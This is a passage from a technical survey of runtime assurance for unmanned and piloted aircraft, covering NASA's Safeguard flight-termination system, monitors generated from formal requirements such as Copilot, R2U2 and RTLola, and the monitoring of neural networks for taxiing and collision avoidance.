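- **Fixed-wing drone:** the device may also have to force the ailerons and rudder to their extreme positions, because the aircraft can glide. With a glide ratio of 10, an aircraft that lost power at 200 m could travel another 2 km. The device must move these surfaces without the autopilot's wiring or power.

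Safeguard is designed on the assumption that losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself a catastrophe. Dill and colleagues argue that if Safeguard reliably keeps the drone over ground where a crash would hurt nobody, the rest of the drone can use cheaper parts that would not pass aviation certification.

Safeguard itself has to be dependable. NASA developed Safeguard's software to its standard for mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft, and the Langley team formally verified many of the polygon functions. But the early prototypes used off-the-shelf hardware, some of it with no reliability estimates, so the proofs do not provide a failure rate for the whole unit.

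### Predicting where the drone would fall

Safeguard calls the limit that the drone must never cross the hard boundary. With each position update, it works through four steps:

1. It calculates ε, the farthest the drone could travel if the flight were terminated now.
2. It measures the distance to the nearest hard boundary.
3. If that distance is less than ρε, where ρ is a factor greater than 1 that the operator chooses, it sends a warning.
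4. If the distance is less than ε, it terminates the flight.

For a multirotor in level flight at height h and speed v, the simplest estimate ignores drag and wind:

ε = v√(2h/g).

At a height of 30 m and a speed of 5 m/s, the drone would fall for about 2.5 seconds and travel 12.4 m horizontally. If ρ is 1.5, Safeguard would warn at about 19 m from the boundary and cut power at 12.4 m. Doubling the speed or quadrupling the height doubles both distances. A drone at 120 m and 20 m/s would need almost 100 m of clear space on every side.

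Ignoring drag can underestimate how far the drone travels, because although drag slows the drone's forward motion, it also slows the fall and gives the wind more time to carry the drone. NASA's software therefore adds allowances for position error, for landing farther away than predicted, and for a sudden acceleration just before the cutoff. With an acceleration of 2 m/s² both forward and upward for 0.55 seconds, the 12.4 m in the example becomes 15.8 m.

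### Warnings, bounces and a simulated fly-away

Young, Dill and colleagues report octocopter flights at Langley in a 2017 paper also titled *SAFEGUARD*. In one series, they flew the drone repeatedly across the edge of a rectangular area and recorded Safeguard's outputs without connecting them to the drone. They found no false alarms or missed detections, but do not say how many times the drone crossed the edge.

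In another test, the octocopter followed a street at 30 m and 8 m/s towards a no-fly zone over an intersection. The warning line triggered a "bounce", in which the drone stopped and backed away. It approached twice more and bounced each time. The later warnings came closer to the zone because the drone was flying more slowly.

The team then simulated an autopilot failure by having the drone ignore the warning. Safeguard sent its terminate signal in time to keep the drone out of the zone. To save the aircraft, the team had the signal trigger a landing instead of a power cut, so this run tested Safeguard's decision but not a physical cutoff.

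Glaab and colleagues also flew Safeguard on a fixed-wing drone at 17 to 25 m/s, about twice the speed of the earlier multirotors. Safeguard only collected data and was not connected to the drone's controls.

### Two real power cuts

NASA tested the physical cutoff while preparing for a drone competition that it later postponed. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights totaling four hours. Safeguard caused no terminations while the drones searched a 50-meter square at speeds up to 5 m/s and altitudes up to 30 m. In eight rehearsals, the team deliberately triggered the terminate signal, which lit a lamp in six cases and fired the cutter on a wire that powered nothing in the other two.

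The team then connected the cutter to the motor power of two drones. Both were supposed to finish a search pattern and fly towards the southwest boundary. The second, a DJI S1000, did so, and Safeguard cut its motor power, dropping it into a net.

The first, a Tarot X6, malfunctioned when its operator switched from manual to automatic flight. It surged upwards, then began an emergency descent without holding its position, and the wind carried it towards the western boundary. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first, and the drone fell inside the boundary. This unplanned failure is stronger evidence that Safeguard works than a rehearsal would be.

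| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height at cutoff | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Horizontal speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Vertical speed | 2.0 m/s downward | 0 |
| Wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Predicted travel, ignoring drag and wind | 11 m | 12 m |
| Actual travel | about 17 m | about 15 m |

The Tarot's log ended before impact, so the team estimated its landing point from the last recorded data and photographs. Both drones traveled farther than the simple formula predicts. Even with the acceleration allowance Safeguard used on the Tarot's flight, the formula gives only about 14.5 m, nearly 3 m less than the estimated distance. The allowances for position error and for the polygon's edge may have covered the remaining distance.

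Geuther and colleagues estimated from the two falls that a drone dropped from 30 m drifts an extra 0.57 m for each knot of wind. At the competition's limit of 15 knots, that adds 8.6 m, so they recommended a 10 m landing buffer. With this buffer added to the 15.8 m in the earlier example, Safeguard would cut power almost 26 m from the boundary. At the first proposed site, a stadium, the search area came within about 27 m of the boundary, which would have left little room for position error. A later site allowed 40 m, but the team had not flown with that boundary.

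Safeguard triggered all ten terminations that the team reports, including the rehearsals, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. The tests also provide little evidence about false terminations over longer periods. In this configuration, Safeguard cut the power if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they disagreed too much. The second source helps to detect a wrong position, but its failure can also bring down the drone. If each source failed independently on one flight in a hundred, about two flights in a hundred would end in a crash, possibly far from any boundary.

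### From a fixed fence to an estimate of risk

In later tests, NASA made Safeguard one of several monitors. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes an octocopter whose research computers assessed risk separately from its off-the-shelf autopilot. The team made 61 flights in which the computers only recorded what they would have done, then 54 in which the computers could command the autopilot.

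| Hazard | Command to the autopilot |
|---|---|
| Predicted fall would cross Safeguard's boundary | Land immediately |
| Satellite navigation fails | Land immediately |
| Battery has less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link fails | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover |
| Risk of losing control | Continue, fly to an assigned landing point, or land immediately |

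If several hazards occur together, an immediate landing takes priority over an assigned landing point, which takes priority over hovering.

For the last hazard in the table, the software estimates the chance of losing control from the wind and the health of the motors and autopilot. It also projects where the drone would hit the ground, and calculates the probability of a casualty from the number of people there, how many are indoors, and the area and energy of the impact. It then uses a table to select a response based on the chance of losing control and the probability of a casualty. A gust that triggers no response over an empty field can therefore cause the software to send the drone to a landing point when people are below.

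According to Neogi and colleagues, an early warning from Safeguard makes the drone hover until the pilot chooses what to do, and an urgent alert makes it land. The pilot can override either response as long as the radio links work. Before the flights, engineers reduced more than 90,000 possible software test cases to 92 distinct failure cases, tested each one, and corrected the errors they found.

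On one flight, the system twice commanded the drone to hover near a building. When the drone then approached a crowd, the system sent it to an assigned landing point, correctly ignoring a simultaneous request to hover. Later, when the drone was between two buildings and over a denser crowd, the system commanded it to land immediately. After each response, the pilot disconnected the research computers and flew the drone past the hazard. The pilot then reconnected the computers, except after the last response.

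The buildings and crowds were simulated, and a fixed wind setting of 8 m/s kept the estimated chance of losing control high. On another flight, the system responded to six hazards, but only the last, a low battery, was real. The tests therefore showed that the software selected the intended commands, but not that its casualty estimates were accurate.

The order to land over the crowd also shows a problem with a fixed ranking. A controlled descent is less violent than a fall, but it could still end among the people whose presence triggered it. The tests did not cover how well the autopilot flew after changing mode, and the pilot took over within seconds.

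The research computers also still depended partly on the autopilot, a weakness Safeguard was meant to remove. They could detect that the autopilot had stopped responding, but they sent their landing command to that same autopilot. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full runtime assurance system would need an independent, highly assured controller to handle such a failure.

### A crash inside the boundary or an escape beyond it

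Cutting the power makes sense when a crash inside the boundary is safer than one outside it. Over an empty, fenced field, the only loss is the drone. In a fly-away, a hexacopter that can fly for 16 minutes at 10 m/s could come down almost 10 km away.

Over people, bringing a drone down can be more dangerous than letting it cross the boundary. A 15-pound drone hitting the ground at 16 m/s, roughly the Tarot's final speed, has as much energy as the same weight dropped from 13 m without air resistance. If the predicted landing point has one person per 10 square meters, and the drone would strike anyone within an area of one square meter, the chance of hitting someone is about 10 percent. If the land beyond the boundary has one person per 1,000 square meters, the chance there is about 0.1 percent, so letting the drone leave would be far safer for people on the ground. But if the boundary protects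 an airport's approach path, the risk of a collision with an airliner could outweigh both risks.

Safeguard does not make this comparison. The operator or regulator must choose the type of termination before the flight. For populated areas, Dill and colleagues suggest that stopping the motors and opening a parachute may be more suitable, but the wind would carry the drone farther. At a descent rate of 5 m/s, a drone would take 6 seconds to come down from 30 m, and a 15-knot wind would carry it about 46 m in that time. NASA's estimate for a fall without a parachute in the same wind was 21 m. A parachute descent would therefore have to begin much farther from the boundary, which could leave no usable space above a city street.

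When a drone can still steer, guiding it to a landing away from people and property is better than using a cutoff. NASA's Safe2Ditch system detects an emergency and provides this guidance. *Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing* (Glaab, Petty and Glaab, 2019) describes flights at Langley in April and May 2019 that tested a new steer-to-clear feature. A drone that no longer obeys commands would still need a cutoff. If it is heading out of its area, the cutoff will usually drop it just inside the boundary, so planners can reduce the danger by keeping people out of that strip. But a GPS failure could bring it down anywhere in the area.

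## Monitors generated from written requirements

Developers wrote the code for DAIDALUS and PolyCARP by hand, then compared it with a verified model on test cases. Other monitors have no verified model. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring ROS2* that correct monitors can be complex to write and that errors in them threaten the whole mission. A faulty monitor can miss the hazard it is meant to detect, or crash and disturb the flight software around it.

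Several research groups therefore write each requirement in a precise notation and use a program to generate the monitor from it. This also leaves less to review. One airspeed monitor took about 200 lines in Copilot, NASA's monitoring language, which generated nearly 4,000 lines of C from them.

### One requirement as a formula

Take the requirement "if a drone loses separation from another aircraft, an avoidance maneuver starts within 2 seconds". Temporal logic can express it exactly, because it has symbols for how conditions change over time. Let s mean that the drone has lost separation, and a that an avoidance maneuver is under way. The requirement becomes

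□(s → ◇[0,2] a).

Here □ means "always", the arrow means "implies", and ◇[0,2] means "at some point from now until 2 time steps from now". In *R2U2*, Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier count such bounds in ticks of the system clock. One tick lasts a second in this example. With ten ticks a second, the same two-second limit would be written [0,20].

Suppose the drone loses separation when another aircraft is within 250 ft horizontally and 50 ft vertically. In the trace below, the vertical distance stays at 30 ft.

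| Time | Horizontal distance | s | a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 330 ft | false | false | No maneuver required |
| 1 s | 290 ft | false | false | No maneuver required |
| 2 s | 240 ft | true | false | Maneuver due by 4 s |
| 3 s | 200 ft | true | false | No verdict yet |
| 4 s | 170 ft | true | false | Violation |
| 5 s | 160 ft | true | true | Maneuver under way, 1 s late |

At 2 seconds the monitor cannot give a verdict, because the formula refers to the future. An equivalent check looks backwards. It reports a violation at time t if

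s(t−2) ∧ ¬a(t−2) ∧ ¬a(t−1) ∧ ¬a(t),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". At 4 seconds all four parts are true. The monitor needs only the current values and the two before them, so its memory has a fixed size.

A maneuver already under way when the drone lost separation satisfies the formula, although a strict reading of "starts" in the English requirement might exclude it.

### NASA's chain from English to C

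*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes Monitoring ICAROUS, a NASA project to generate monitors for the ICAROUS drone software. The paper follows one requirement through that process: in flight, the drone must stay at least 250 ft horizontally or 50 ft vertically from an intruder.

1. **English to FRETish.** An engineer rewrites the requirement in FRETish, a restricted form of English with fixed fields. The scope is flight mode, the component is the aircraft, the timing is "always", and the response is to satisfy "horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50". An optional condition field can limit when the requirement applies.
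2. **FRETish to logic.** NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates the sentence into temporal logic, in both forward-looking and backward-looking versions.
3. **Logic to Copilot.** A program called Ogma converts the backward-looking formula into Copilot, which treats each signal as a stream of values over time.
4. **Copilot to C.** Copilot generates the C code. Ogma also generates an application that feeds the monitor data from ICAROUS and handles any violations.

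Before it generates code, Copilot checks that no stream depends on future values and that each needs only a limited history. The C program keeps that history in a ring buffer, a fixed-length array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. The program allocates no extra memory while it runs and contains no loops or recursion, so engineers can predict its memory use and running time.

In 2020 the project was still in progress and had no flight results, but the team had found two practical problems. FRET lets engineers use any variable name, but a monitor works only if each name corresponds to a real signal in ICAROUS. Each new requirement also needs new C code, so engineers would have to reinstall the software before a flight instead of just changing its settings. Dutle and colleagues suggested preparing common monitors in advance and leaving the operator to fill in the numbers. An altitude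 ceiling in the drone's settings could then become a monitored requirement automatically.

### What the proofs cover

No proof can show that an engineer chose the right FRETish sentence. The project's own example shows how easily the meaning can change. The English requires "at least 250 ft", while the FRETish version requires more than 250 ft, which is a harmless difference. But the same paper elsewhere describes the setting as 250 ft horizontally *and* 50 ft vertically. FRET would translate either version correctly, but this one, taken literally, would report a violation when an aircraft passed 1,000 ft directly overhead.

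To help engineers notice such mistakes, FRET explains each requirement in words and diagrams and lets them simulate it (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*). Even so, *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) says that converting requirements to FRETish by hand can introduce errors in large projects. It adds that engineers have had to use auxiliary variables for situations that the language cannot express directly.

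NASA first checked the translation from FRETish to logic with systematic tests on traces up to a certain length. In 2022, members of the team published a proof of the translation's correctness in the theorem prover PVS. Dutle and colleagues describe Ogma, the tool for the next step, as a prototype and mention no proof of its translation.

The most recent evidence is for the last step. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which attempts a separate proof for each monitor that Copilot compiles to C. It first checks that the Copilot program and the C program start in matching states. It then checks that both programs raise the same alarms in a step and end it in matching states if their states matched before it. Together, these checks cover runs of any length. The tool also proves either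 that neither program can crash or that both crash on the same inputs.

CopilotVerifier exposed errors in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory. In one case, the generated C code returned 1 for the sign of zero, although Copilot defines it as 0. The developers have fixed all the errors that Scott and colleagues list.

The tool also verified a monitor for the well-clear boundary between aircraft, proving the main condition in less than a second. But it does not analyze how operations on decimal numbers work, so it can prove that both programs apply the same operations in the same order without proving that the rounded results are accurate enough near the boundary. Users must also trust the compiler that turns the C code into machine code.

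### R2U2 combines logic with diagnosis

R2U2, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center and partner institutions, checks temporal-logic formulas on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure as a custom circuit. The circuit is separate from the flight computer, so it does not slow the flight software, and an attacker cannot reprogram it in flight.

A violated formula often has several possible causes. If a drone's altitude reading suddenly changes, the laser altimeter may have failed, or someone may be sending false GPS signals. R2U2 passes the results of its formulas to a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each cause.

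Suppose, with invented numbers, that the altimeter fails on 1 percent of flights and an attacker interferes with GPS on 0.1 percent. Given only the jump in altitude, a failed altimeter is ten times as likely as an attack. The monitor then detects a sudden change in GPS signal strength, which occurs in 80 percent of attacks but only 2 percent of altimeter failures. Multiplying the percentages gives 0.1 × 80 = 8 for an attack and 1 × 2 = 2 for a failed altimeter, so an attack is now four times as likely. This result depends on the starting probabilities, which are hard to estimate for rare attacks.

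Schumann and colleagues also give a formula for a suspicious pattern, in which the aircraft begins to oscillate 100 to 200 ticks after someone changes its control settings:

□(change ∧ ◇[100,200] oscillation).

Because □ usually means "always", the formula requires the settings to change at every tick. To detect a single change, it should begin with ◇ ("eventually"). Even specialists can write a formula that doesn't match their description, and a correct translator would preserve the mismatch.

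Most of the experiments in *R2U2* were run on a laboratory rig with the flight computer of a DragonEye, a NASA drone with a 1.1-meter wingspan. R2U2 received its sensor values through the flight software, so this version could not detect an attack that crashed the software.

### Lola on German research drones

Lola is a language for streams, like Copilot, and it makes averages and other statistics easy to express. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018) applied it to the ARTIS drones of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They interviewed the engineers responsible for each component and wrote the specifications with them. The monitors checked for problems such as jumps in GPS position and landings that took too long.

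This first version of the monitor ran on the same flight computer as the control software, so the team tested whether it caused delays. In simulations on the actual flight computer, the navigation and control software kept running at 50 cycles a second. The timing shifted slightly when the monitor processed 100 readings in one burst.

In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) moved the monitors of DLR's superARTIS helicopter to an FPGA. They used RTLola, a later version of the language that handles sensors reporting at different rates. Each of the three specifications needed at most 600 bytes of memory and about 2 watts at peak.

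A precisely specified rule can still be a poor test. One sample rule calculates position from the accelerometer and triggers if the result differs from the GPS position by more than 0.5 m. A constant accelerometer error of only 0.01 m/s² would produce a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 m after ten seconds, so the rule would soon trigger even with a nearly perfect sensor. The longer specification in the same paper instead uses ten-second averages related to speed.

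### Live flights and replayed recordings

Monitors from these projects have flown, but much of the evidence about what they can catch comes from recordings and laboratory tests.

| Monitor | Vehicle or data | Type of test | What it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, airspeed | Edge 540 subscale aircraft | Live flights | Sensor and computer faults that the team introduced |
| Copilot, radio messages | Edge 540 subscale aircraft | Live flights | Positions that later revealed a GPS problem |
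| Copilot, radio messages | 660 megabytes of data from laboratory tests | Replay | 32 false messages hidden within real ones |
| Copilot, mode changes | NASA Langley drones | Live flights | No detections reported |
| R2U2, attacks | DragonEye flight computer | Mostly laboratory rig | Simulated attacks |
| RTLola, geofence and sensors | superARTIS and GPS recordings | Replay | 12 fence crossings and 149 sensor alarms |
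| RTLola, flight status | VoloDrone | Live flight | No detections reported |

The airspeed flights tested the monitors against known faults. The aircraft had five airspeed tubes and four small computers, which exchanged readings and voted on the result. In each of five flights, one computer sent random values to the others, and the team blocked different numbers of tubes. The three healthy computers closely agreed on the airspeed with up to two tubes blocked, but they agreed on a wrong value when three were blocked.

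The Langley monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To justify flying the monitors, the team supplied CopilotVerifier's proof along with tests for crashes, memory use and running time.

In the superARTIS replay, RTLola detected all 12 times that the recorded flight path crossed the geofence. In a different recording, people pushed an aircraft by hand around an enclosed yard, where reflected signals disrupted its GPS. The monitor raised 113 alarms about GPS alone and 36 about mismatches between GPS and the motion sensors. Many of these alarms shared a cause, such as too few satellites, so there were fewer than 149 separate faults. The replay supplied data at the original rate, which makes it a good test of detection, but the monitor could not affect the flight.

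RTLola later flew on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kg. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) used the same specifications on recordings, in simulations and on flight hardware, and used some of them in flight. One requirement was that a remote-control computer switch to a second controller within 200 milliseconds of losing its connection to the first. In the test flight, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station.

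According to *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, Copilot has developed from research software into an engineering tool that meets NASA's Class D software rules. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) teaches RTLola by building a monitor that detects traffic near a drone. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reviews four projects that used FRET. In one of them, generated monitors identified violations while a robotic system was running.

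### An alarm still needs a response

In the trace above, the monitor reports a violation at 4 seconds but does not turn the drone. Copilot's C code can only call a function that other engineers must write. In Monitoring ICAROUS, the alarm goes to an operator, who can return the aircraft to a safe state. Volocopter's monitor likewise informed a pilot, and the team left automatic responses for later work. CopilotVerifier's proof does not cover any of these responses.

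The alarm must also leave time for the response. The superARTIS rule triggered only after the aircraft had crossed the fence. The later Volocopter version estimates the time until a crossing, so engineers could set its alarm to trigger beforehand.

A monitor generated from written requirements checks only what those requirements cover. Adolf and colleagues observe that failures often come from incomplete or contradictory requirements rather than coding errors. When traffic reports stopped during the 2022 landing tests of ICAROUS, a separation monitor using the same data would have reported nothing. A second requirement, that traffic reports arrive at least every two seconds, could have revealed the missing data. The superARTIS monitor had a similar rule for GPS that triggered if fewer than ten readings arrived in three seconds.

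## Neural networks for taxiing and collision avoidance, 2019 to 2022

The generated monitors mostly checked conventional flight software and its sensors. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted similar protection for neural networks, and its Assured Autonomy program funded two demonstrations on experimental Boeing systems. One used a network to guide an aircraft along a runway from camera images, and the other used a network to plan a route around another aircraft. Collins Aerospace worked on the safety technology with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota.

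### Steering by camera

Boeing's taxi network receives images from a camera on the wing and estimates two numbers. The *cross-track error* is the aircraft's distance from the centerline, and the *heading error* is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centerline. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer.

The controller steers the aircraft using the network's estimate, so a wrong estimate can take the aircraft off course. If the network places an aircraft 3 m to the right of the centerline when it is on the line, the controller will steer left until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft 3 m to the left of the centerline.

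*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version of the network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Each input image has 360 × 200 pixels in three color channels, or 216,000 numbers.

The main hazard is running off the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, when the centerline markings may be hard to see. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched a flight simulator for conditions in which the network failed. In some of them, the aircraft left the runway entirely. Retraining the network on these cases eliminated several failures, but such a search cannot prove that none remain.

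### Position estimates that bypass the network

The runtime assurance system makes its own estimates of the cross-track error, using conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. Collins Aerospace describes three monitors:

| Monitor | How it estimates the cross-track error | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the movement measured by GPS velocity | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centerline from edges and patterns in the image | When GPS is unavailable or its error is larger than the vision monitor's |
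| Inertial | Works out movement from measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available |

The GPS and inertial estimates drift because small errors add up. A sideways velocity error of 0.05 m/s would put the GPS estimate off by 1.5 m after 30 seconds. Errors in the inertial estimate grow even faster. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best available estimate from the other two.

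A *monitor selector* continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence, rather than taking a vote when the monitors disagree. This keeps a poor estimate from distorting a good one, but only if the confidence values are right. If GPS signals reflected off a hangar and the calculated error stayed small, the selector would keep using the wrong position.

A *contingency manager* then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The backup is braking, and it is much easier to design than a backup for flight because an aircraft on the ground can stop. However, an aircraft stopped on a runway obstructs other aircraft. Collins made avoiding unnecessary stops one of the system's goals.

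Slowing down first lets the system wait longer before ordering a halt. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centerline, the monitor's estimate may be wrong by 1 m, and the aircraft is drifting away from the line at an angle of 3 degrees. If it brakes at 2 m/s² from 25 knots, it needs about 41 m to stop and moves another 2.2 m sideways, so the system must order a halt when the estimated offset reaches 1.8 m. At half the speed, the aircraft moves only 0.5 m sideways while stopping, so the system can wait until the estimated offset reaches about 3.5 m. In the extra time, the network may produce a better estimate, or the monitor's uncertainty may shrink.

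Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Collins used it to decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

The team generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both were correct. Like the DAIDALUS proofs, these do not cover errors in the position data.

### Networks trained at the wrong time of day

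To test the system, Collins used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and guided the aircraft at 4 p.m. Another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

Collins's presentation does not give the number of runs, interventions or false alarms, or specify whether the runs used an aircraft or a simulator. It shows that the design can catch a bad network, but not how often it would miss one or stop an aircraft needlessly.

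The chosen defect also favored the monitors, because changing sunlight can cause errors in a camera network but does not affect GPS. A harder test would be a worn or snow-covered centerline during a GPS outage. The network and the vision monitor both depend on a visible line, so they could fail together, leaving only the inertial estimate, which drifts quickly.

### A network that plans a way around traffic

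The program next worked on avoiding another aircraft in flight. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe the Boeing network in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. They trained it by reinforcement learning for a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. The network receives eight numbers: the speed and heading of each aircraft, and the distance and angle to the intruder and to the goal. It uses them to choose turns and speed changes.

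In training, an encounter scored 100 points if the aircraft kept at least 1,000 m from the intruder and returned to its route. It scored −10 if the aircraft stayed clear but did not return to its route, and −100 if the aircraft came too close. Training took about a million encounters, equivalent to three years of flying.

Connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations, because the training simulator was much simpler than a real aircraft. The team instead ran the network repeatedly in that simulator and converted the resulting path into a route of 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart. The aircraft's existing controller then flew the route and corrected for the differences between the simulator and the aircraft. The simulator limited turns to 3 degrees per second, while the Caravan can turn at 5, so the controller could turn faster than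 the route required.

Producing the whole route takes less than 60 milliseconds. Before the aircraft starts to follow the route, a software monitor can compare all of it with the intruder's expected path. A single turn command would give the monitor little information about where the aircraft will be in five minutes.

### Comparing two routes before flying either

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sets out how the runtime assurance system used this. When the detect-and-avoid equipment raises an alert, the network and a separate backup planner each produce an avoidance route. The system then takes these steps:

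1. It predicts the intruder's path from its broadcast position.
2. It predicts the path of its own aircraft along each of the two routes.
3. It assesses whether each route would keep the aircraft well clear.
4. It selects one of the routes and passes it on for the aircraft to fly.

The backup was another planned route, whereas the F-16's Auto GCAS uses a fixed pull-up. Cofer does not describe the maneuvers the backup planner chose. Osipychev and colleagues add that a monitor can track how far the aircraft strays from the planned path and, if the error grows too large, request a new route or switch to a backup mode.

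The two planners and the monitor all relied on the intruder's broadcasts, so a missing or false position could cause all three to fail. Collins's stated goal was to ensure separation under certain assumptions about how the traffic would behave. Boeing's training included only one intruder at a time and, like the DAIDALUS proofs, assumed that the intruder held its course.

### The simulations and the 2021 flights

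In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 percent of the time, failing roughly 200 times. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network should not operate without a safety layer.

That layer would not have prevented every failure. Most of the failures began with the intruder so close, and at such an angle, that a conflict was probably inevitable. A backup planner starting from the same position would probably fail too. Preventing these failures would take an earlier alert, which depends on the sensors and the alerting thresholds.

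The team demonstrated the system on full-size aircraft in 2021 at Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake, Washington. The Caravan was the demonstration aircraft, and a second aircraft acted as the intruder. In the abstract of the talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer describes the flights as using runtime assurance to "guarantee" that the network would show no unintended behavior. That is too strong if it refers to the network itself, which could still plan a bad route for the monitor to reject.

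Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper. Cofer's 2023 presentation shows ordinary encounters from several directions, a moving storm cell, a deliberately defective network, and a case in which the system replanned to look further ahead. It does not distinguish flown cases from simulated ones or give the number of encounters, switches to the backup, or false alarms. The flights are good evidence that engineers could integrate the parts on a real aircraft, but they do not support an estimate of how reliably the monitor rejects bad routes.

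### Flaws found after the flights

A later analysis showed that a successful flight test can leave much undiscovered. *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) examined a version of the network that controlled only the aircraft's direction. Marabou is a program that takes a rule and a range of inputs, then either finds an input for which the network breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

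The required separation was now 2,000 m. The team looked at the moment when the aircraft are exactly that far apart and asked whether the network could choose a turn that brings them closer. The distance between them changes at the rate

dd/dt = v_i cos α − v_o cos φ,

where v_i and v_o are the speeds of the intruder and the network's aircraft. The line from the network's aircraft to the intruder makes an angle α with the intruder's path and an angle φ with the path of the network's aircraft. If the speeds are equal and both angles lie between 0 and 180 degrees, the aircraft get closer whenever φ is smaller than α.

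The network could turn the aircraft by at most 3 degrees in each one-second step, so no turn could change the outcome when the two headings differed by 3 degrees or more. The team therefore searched only cases in which they differed by less than 3 degrees. Marabou found violations at every intruder angle the team sampled.

These violations are less alarming than they may sound. Two aircraft flying at 60 m/s on such nearly parallel courses close at no more than about 6 m/s, so they would need over five minutes to close the 2,000 m between them. The analysis also looked at single moments and did not show that an ordinary encounter would lead to a violation.

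The team wrote down the expected behavior for six situations, including a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind, and the network behaved differently in five. In a separate test, a change of 0.02 in the normalized inputs, equivalent to 3.6 degrees for an angle, switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn. Sensor noise of that size could make the aircraft weave from side to side.

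Liu and colleagues attributed the violations to training that seldom reached these critical situations. They suggested adding the cases that Marabou found to the training data. A runtime monitor could also reject many of the resulting routes.

### Why a perception network is harder to bound

The same analysis would be much harder for the taxi network. The collision avoidance network has eight inputs with clear meanings, so engineers can write a rule such as "turn away from an intruder that is dangerously close". Nobody can write a rule specifying which combinations of 216,000 pixel values show a centerline 2 m to the left. In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath cite this lack of specifications, the size of such networks and their sensitivity to small changes in the surroundings as obstacles. Cofer proposed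 starting certification with networks that have a few numerical inputs, and expected vision networks to remain a problem where aviation demands the highest levels of assurance.

Runtime checks are also harder for the taxi network. A monitor can test a planned route against the positions of both aircraft. But if the taxi network's output places the aircraft on the centerline, the monitor cannot tell from that output alone whether it is wrong. It needs another measurement of the aircraft's position, from a source that the network's errors cannot affect.

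Such a source can often be accurate enough for the monitor without being accurate enough to replace the network. A position estimate that may be wrong by 2 m is too rough for following a painted line closely, but it can still show that an aircraft is 8 m off the line. On a runway, engineers can combine GPS with a stored map. No such map shows stray vehicles or animals, so checking a network that looks for them might require an independent detector as complex as the network. Collins raised this problem in 2020, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

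Some researchers have therefore tried to monitor a perception network through its outputs alone. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes replacing the network with a simplified model, which can allow for the worst possible estimates. A model checker then works out the conditions the estimates must meet for the whole system to stay safe, and the monitor checks those conditions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to a 24-layer version of the taxi network, with a simplified model of the aircraft's motion.

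Output checks can catch inconsistent estimates, such as a jump from 1 m left of the line to 3 m right of it in a tenth of a second. They could miss a steady error of 3 m, because each estimate would agree with the one before.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) estimates how often perception errors would lead to unsafe behavior. It models the camera and network as a source of random errors, then combines them with the controller and the aircraft's motion. The estimate depends on how well the images used to build the model represent the light, weather and camera faults that the aircraft will meet. Work by He and Schumann combined statistical analysis of a centerline-tracking network with the R2U2 monitors, whose diagnoses could trigger a switch to a simpler fallback.

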